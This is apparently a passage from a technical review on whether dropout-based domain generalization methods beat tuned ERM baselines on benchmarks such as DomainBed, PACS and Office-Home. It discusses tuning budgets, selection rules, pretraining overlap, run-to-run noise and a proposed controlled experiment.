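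With source validation, the best of the eight special methods averaged 67.2%, against 67.0% for ERM. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. None of the eight methods removed features. RSC, which does, was later added to DomainBed and did no better than ERM there.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz said that their result does not refute earlier work, because other methods might also improve with the same tuning. Later summaries often make stronger claims. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. This is plausible, but DomainBed did not rerun most of the methods whose published scores its ERM baseline beat.

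### The dropout inside the baseline

DomainBed's ERM baseline already tunes the dropout rate just before the last linear layer, choosing 0, 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. A search of twenty draws includes each rate about seven times on average, so it almost always covers all three.

DomainBed's ERM can apply dropout to the channel averages of the last feature map, at rates up to 50%. Zeroing one average has the same effect on the prediction as zeroing the whole channel, so ERM can include random channel dropout at the end of the network.

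A method that beats this baseline improves on tuned dropout in the last layer, but one that only matches it could still be better than no dropout. The published averages do not separate runs by dropout rate, so readers cannot tell how much of ERM's accuracy depends on the dropout layer. Zhang and Bottou gained 1.3 points from a rate of 0.5 in the same layer, but validation on source domains may not pick that rate, because it favours accuracy on those domains.

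Papers that follow DomainBed also differ in how they choose the dropout rate. *DSP-Reg* (2026) takes its rates from DomainBed's range. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) searches rates up to 0.8 for a method unrelated to dropout. If its baselines were limited to rates of 0.5 or below, some of its gain might come from dropout.

The selection rules also differ. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports results with oracle selection. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results with both oracle selection and source validation, but tries only five combinations of settings per method. With five random draws from DomainBed's range, 13% of searches would never try a dropout rate of 0.5. *Moment Alignment* defends oracle selection by arguing that nobody is likely to deploy a model without checking it on some target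 data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already raised the main objection, that anyone with labelled target data could train on that data.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

ERM has remained hard to beat. In the Montreal group's comparison for *High-Rate Mixout*, only Mixout and the combinations of 18 models did better than ERM. Very large dropout failed to improve on it. CORAL, which aligns the statistics of features across domains, averaged 0.45 points less than ERM, although it had been the best method in the original DomainBed study.

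*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested the same question on motion-sensor data. No alternative training objective significantly beat ERM under either of the two kinds of shift tested, and several were significantly worse under one of them only. The most competitive alternative was ERM++, which is ERM with an improved training recipe. It beat plain ERM in 52.9% of runs, and its 0.8-point gain was not significant. The networks started from random weights, so overlap with pretraining data cannot explain the result. The published comparison covers training objectives and does not isolate dropout.

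In the most recent study, *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) asked whether holding out whole source domains picks better settings than ordinary source validation. Zaveri drew 64 combinations of six settings, including dropout rates from 0 to 0.6, for a ResNet-18 with only its last block and classifier trainable. Zaveri then designed a new rule, guided by target accuracies on VLCS and Office-Home. The rule keeps the 16 combinations with the best source validation scores, and among these selects for high and even accuracy across held-out source domains.

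Zaveri fixed this rule before testing it on Terra Incognita and on SVIRO, a set of synthetic car-interior images in which each car model is a domain. The new rule beat source validation by 0.10 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96. It did better on five of the 14 unseen domains and worse on nine. The interval includes both a small gain and a small loss, so the study gives no good reason to abandon source validation, but it does not show that the two rules are equally good.

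In the same experiments, the best combination of settings on VLCS and Office-Home beat the median one by 2.8 to 9.5 points, depending on the unseen domain. Most of the dropout gains in earlier sections fall within or below that range. A researcher who tunes a new method carefully but copies the baseline's settings from an older paper could therefore produce a similar gain by accident.

### Last epoch or best epoch

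PLACE and DomainDrop also differ in which epoch they evaluate. PLACE uses the last epoch because its dropout rate rises until the end, so an earlier network would have trained at lower rates. DomainDrop uses the epoch with the best source validation score. If the baseline overfits late in training, choosing the best epoch can raise its accuracy more than that of a method that already limits overfitting. Comparing the two at the last epoch would then exaggerate the benefit of dropout. Nobody has reported results for PLACE and its baseline under both rules, so the size of this effect is unknown.

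Yu and colleagues describe a subtler way for target data to influence the result. Researchers can follow source validation exactly but search a range of settings that they narrowed after seeing target accuracies. Yu and colleagues estimated that choosing settings on the target can add 1.26 points for one group of domains in NICO++, a large collection of photographs with different backgrounds, and 0.49 for the other. These gains fell by a third and by half, respectively, when the same settings had to serve two unseen domains at once. They therefore recommend testing each trained network on several unseen domains.

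### Photographs from pretraining

ImageNet overlaps with more than the photo domain of PACS. *NICO++* (2022) warns that ImageNet's photographs also resemble the real domain of DomainNet, and that their varied backgrounds may give the network knowledge of supposedly unseen domains.

To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with training only the last layer on frozen features. The frozen version can learn much less from the source domains, so it relies more on pretraining. They also measured each domain's distance from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a pretrained network's features on two sets of images.

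| Unseen domain | Distance from ImageNet | Frozen features (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real | 57 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0 | 61.1 |
| Office-Home, product | 78 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| Office-Home, clipart | 92 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| PACS, paintings | 128 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Fine-tuning on the source domains lowered accuracy on domains similar to ImageNet. Yu and colleagues interpret this as leakage from pretraining, but part of the drop may occur because fine-tuning damages pretrained features, as it did in experiments by Kumar and colleagues. Under either explanation, a method can improve accuracy on these domains by preserving what the network learned in pretraining, without learning anything more general from the source domains.

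Overlap with the pretraining photographs is unlikely to explain dropout's gain on PACS, since most of that gain comes from sketches, the domain furthest from ImageNet. On Office-Home, however, a frozen ResNet-18 scored 62.3% in Yu and colleagues' tests, 2 points above the fine-tuned baseline in the PLACE paper. Freezing the features might therefore have produced about a third of PLACE's gain there, although the two papers used different training settings.

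RSC did better relative to other methods when Yu and colleagues changed the pretraining. With the usual pretrained ResNet-50, RSC averaged 69.0% over five benchmarks and ERM 69.6%. With a ResNet-50 pretrained by MoCo-v2, which learns from images without labels, RSC averaged 67.9% and ERM 65.7%, and RSC was ahead on every benchmark. Its rank among ten methods rose from seventh to second. RSC also ranked second with a vision transformer pretrained without labels, but led ERM by only 0.2 points.

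This may be because pretraining with labels already gives the last layers several good features for each class, so RSC has less to add. But Yu and colleagues also changed the search budget and, on the two largest benchmarks, the number of unseen domains. The improvement is a good reason to repeat the other dropout comparisons with this kind of pretraining.

Another option is to keep the usual pretrained network and split the test images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) splits images by how well a pretrained image–text model already matches them with their labels. A dropout gain on the poorly matched images would be harder to credit to pretraining. Images with very low match scores need checking first, because most of them are mislabelled.

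### Dropout combined with other methods

Augmentation and dropout can both remove colour or texture, so their gains may overlap. Guo and colleagues tested PLACE on a plain baseline and on a stronger one that randomly distorts the training images and swaps style statistics between them.

| Benchmark and network | PLACE's gain over the plain baseline (points) | PLACE's gain over the augmented baseline (points) |
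|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 2.87 | 1.40 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 3.15 | 1.93 |
| VLCS, ResNet-18 | 4.96 | 1.34 |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 5.77 | 3.52 |

PLACE still helps in all four cases, but augmentation reduces its gain by between 39% and 73%. The second column is a better estimate of what dropout would add for someone who already uses strong augmentation. PLACE's highest published PACS score, 89.03%, combines dropout with both forms of augmentation, so comparing it with a plain baseline would attribute the combined gain to dropout alone.

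DomainDrop's consistency loss causes a similar problem. When added last, it accounts for 13% of the method's total gain on PACS and 21% on Office-Home, but these shares depend on the order in which the components are added.

### The size of the gains

Some gains are too large to be noise. DomainDrop raised accuracy on PACS sketches by 13.2 points, while the baseline varied by about 1.5 points between runs. Differences of one or two points on a benchmark average are harder to distinguish from noise, especially when they come from three runs.

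*High-Rate Mixout* reran very large dropout and reports average accuracies of 67.77 ± 0.93% for ERM and 67.35 ± 0.63% for dropout. The ± values are simple averages of the errors on the five benchmarks, which overstate the uncertainty because independent errors partly cancel. Combining the errors for the separate domains as independent standard errors gives about 0.3 for ERM and 0.2 for dropout. On this estimate, dropout's deficit of 0.4 points could be chance, but a gain of 2 points, like the one Zhang and Bottou reported on four of these benchmarks, would have been detectable.

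Accuracy on individual domains is noisier. When Zaveri trained the same configuration with different random seeds, accuracy had a median standard deviation of 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. In 11 of the 14 domains, the new selection rule picked better settings than source validation under some seeds and worse ones under others. Zaveri trained for only 200 steps, and accuracy may vary less with longer training.

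Changing the pretrained network often improves accuracy more than adding dropout. In Zhang and Bottou's tests, better pretraining on the same photographs helped as much as very large dropout. On Office-Home, Yu and colleagues got 58.5% accuracy from a fine-tuned ResNet-18, 65.5% from a ResNet-50 and 73.5% from a vision transformer. The 7.0-point gain from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 is larger than any dropout gain on that benchmark in the PLACE and DomainDrop papers.

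### An experiment that would isolate random removal

None of the published comparisons uses a shared tuning budget and several benchmarks to separate the effect of removing features from the effect of choosing which ones to remove. Michalkiewicz and colleagues came closest by comparing random and gradient-based masks in the same positions, but they did so only on PACS. A full test would train the same pretrained network in four ways.

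| Training | Channels removed for each image |
|---|---|
| No masks | none |
| Random masks | a random share p |
| Guided masks | the share p with the highest scores for that image |
| Shuffled guided masks | the guided mask of a different image |

Guided masks could use RSC's gradients or DomainDrop's domain scores to choose which channels to remove. Comparing random masks with no masks measures the effect of removing features, and comparing guided masks with random masks measures the effect of guidance. Shuffling the guided masks across images would remove each channel just as often, but regardless of what is in the image. If the shuffled masks worked as well as the guided ones, the benefit would come from suppressing certain channels throughout training, and scoring each image separately would be unnecessary.

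Everything else would have to match, including which blocks have masks, the share of images masked, the rescaling, the augmentation and the number of training steps. Researchers would turn off DomainBed's dropout layer in all four versions and use a consistency loss in either all the masked versions or none. DomainDrop's discriminator trains the main network through its reversed gradient even without masks, so researchers would need to control for this, for example by blocking that gradient or running the discriminator in all four versions.

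Researchers would try each version with 20 combinations of the other settings at each dropout rate and use source validation to choose among them. They should report target accuracy at every rate, not just the one selected by source validation, which may be too low for the unseen domain. They could choose the blocks and the range of rates on PACS, then keep them fixed for the other benchmarks, as Zaveri did with the selection rule.

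The test would also need more runs than the three or five used in most of the papers compared here. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as on Terra Incognita, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. For a one-point gain to be twice its standard error, each version would need about 40 runs on a single domain, or about 10 on each of four domains if the gain is averaged over them.
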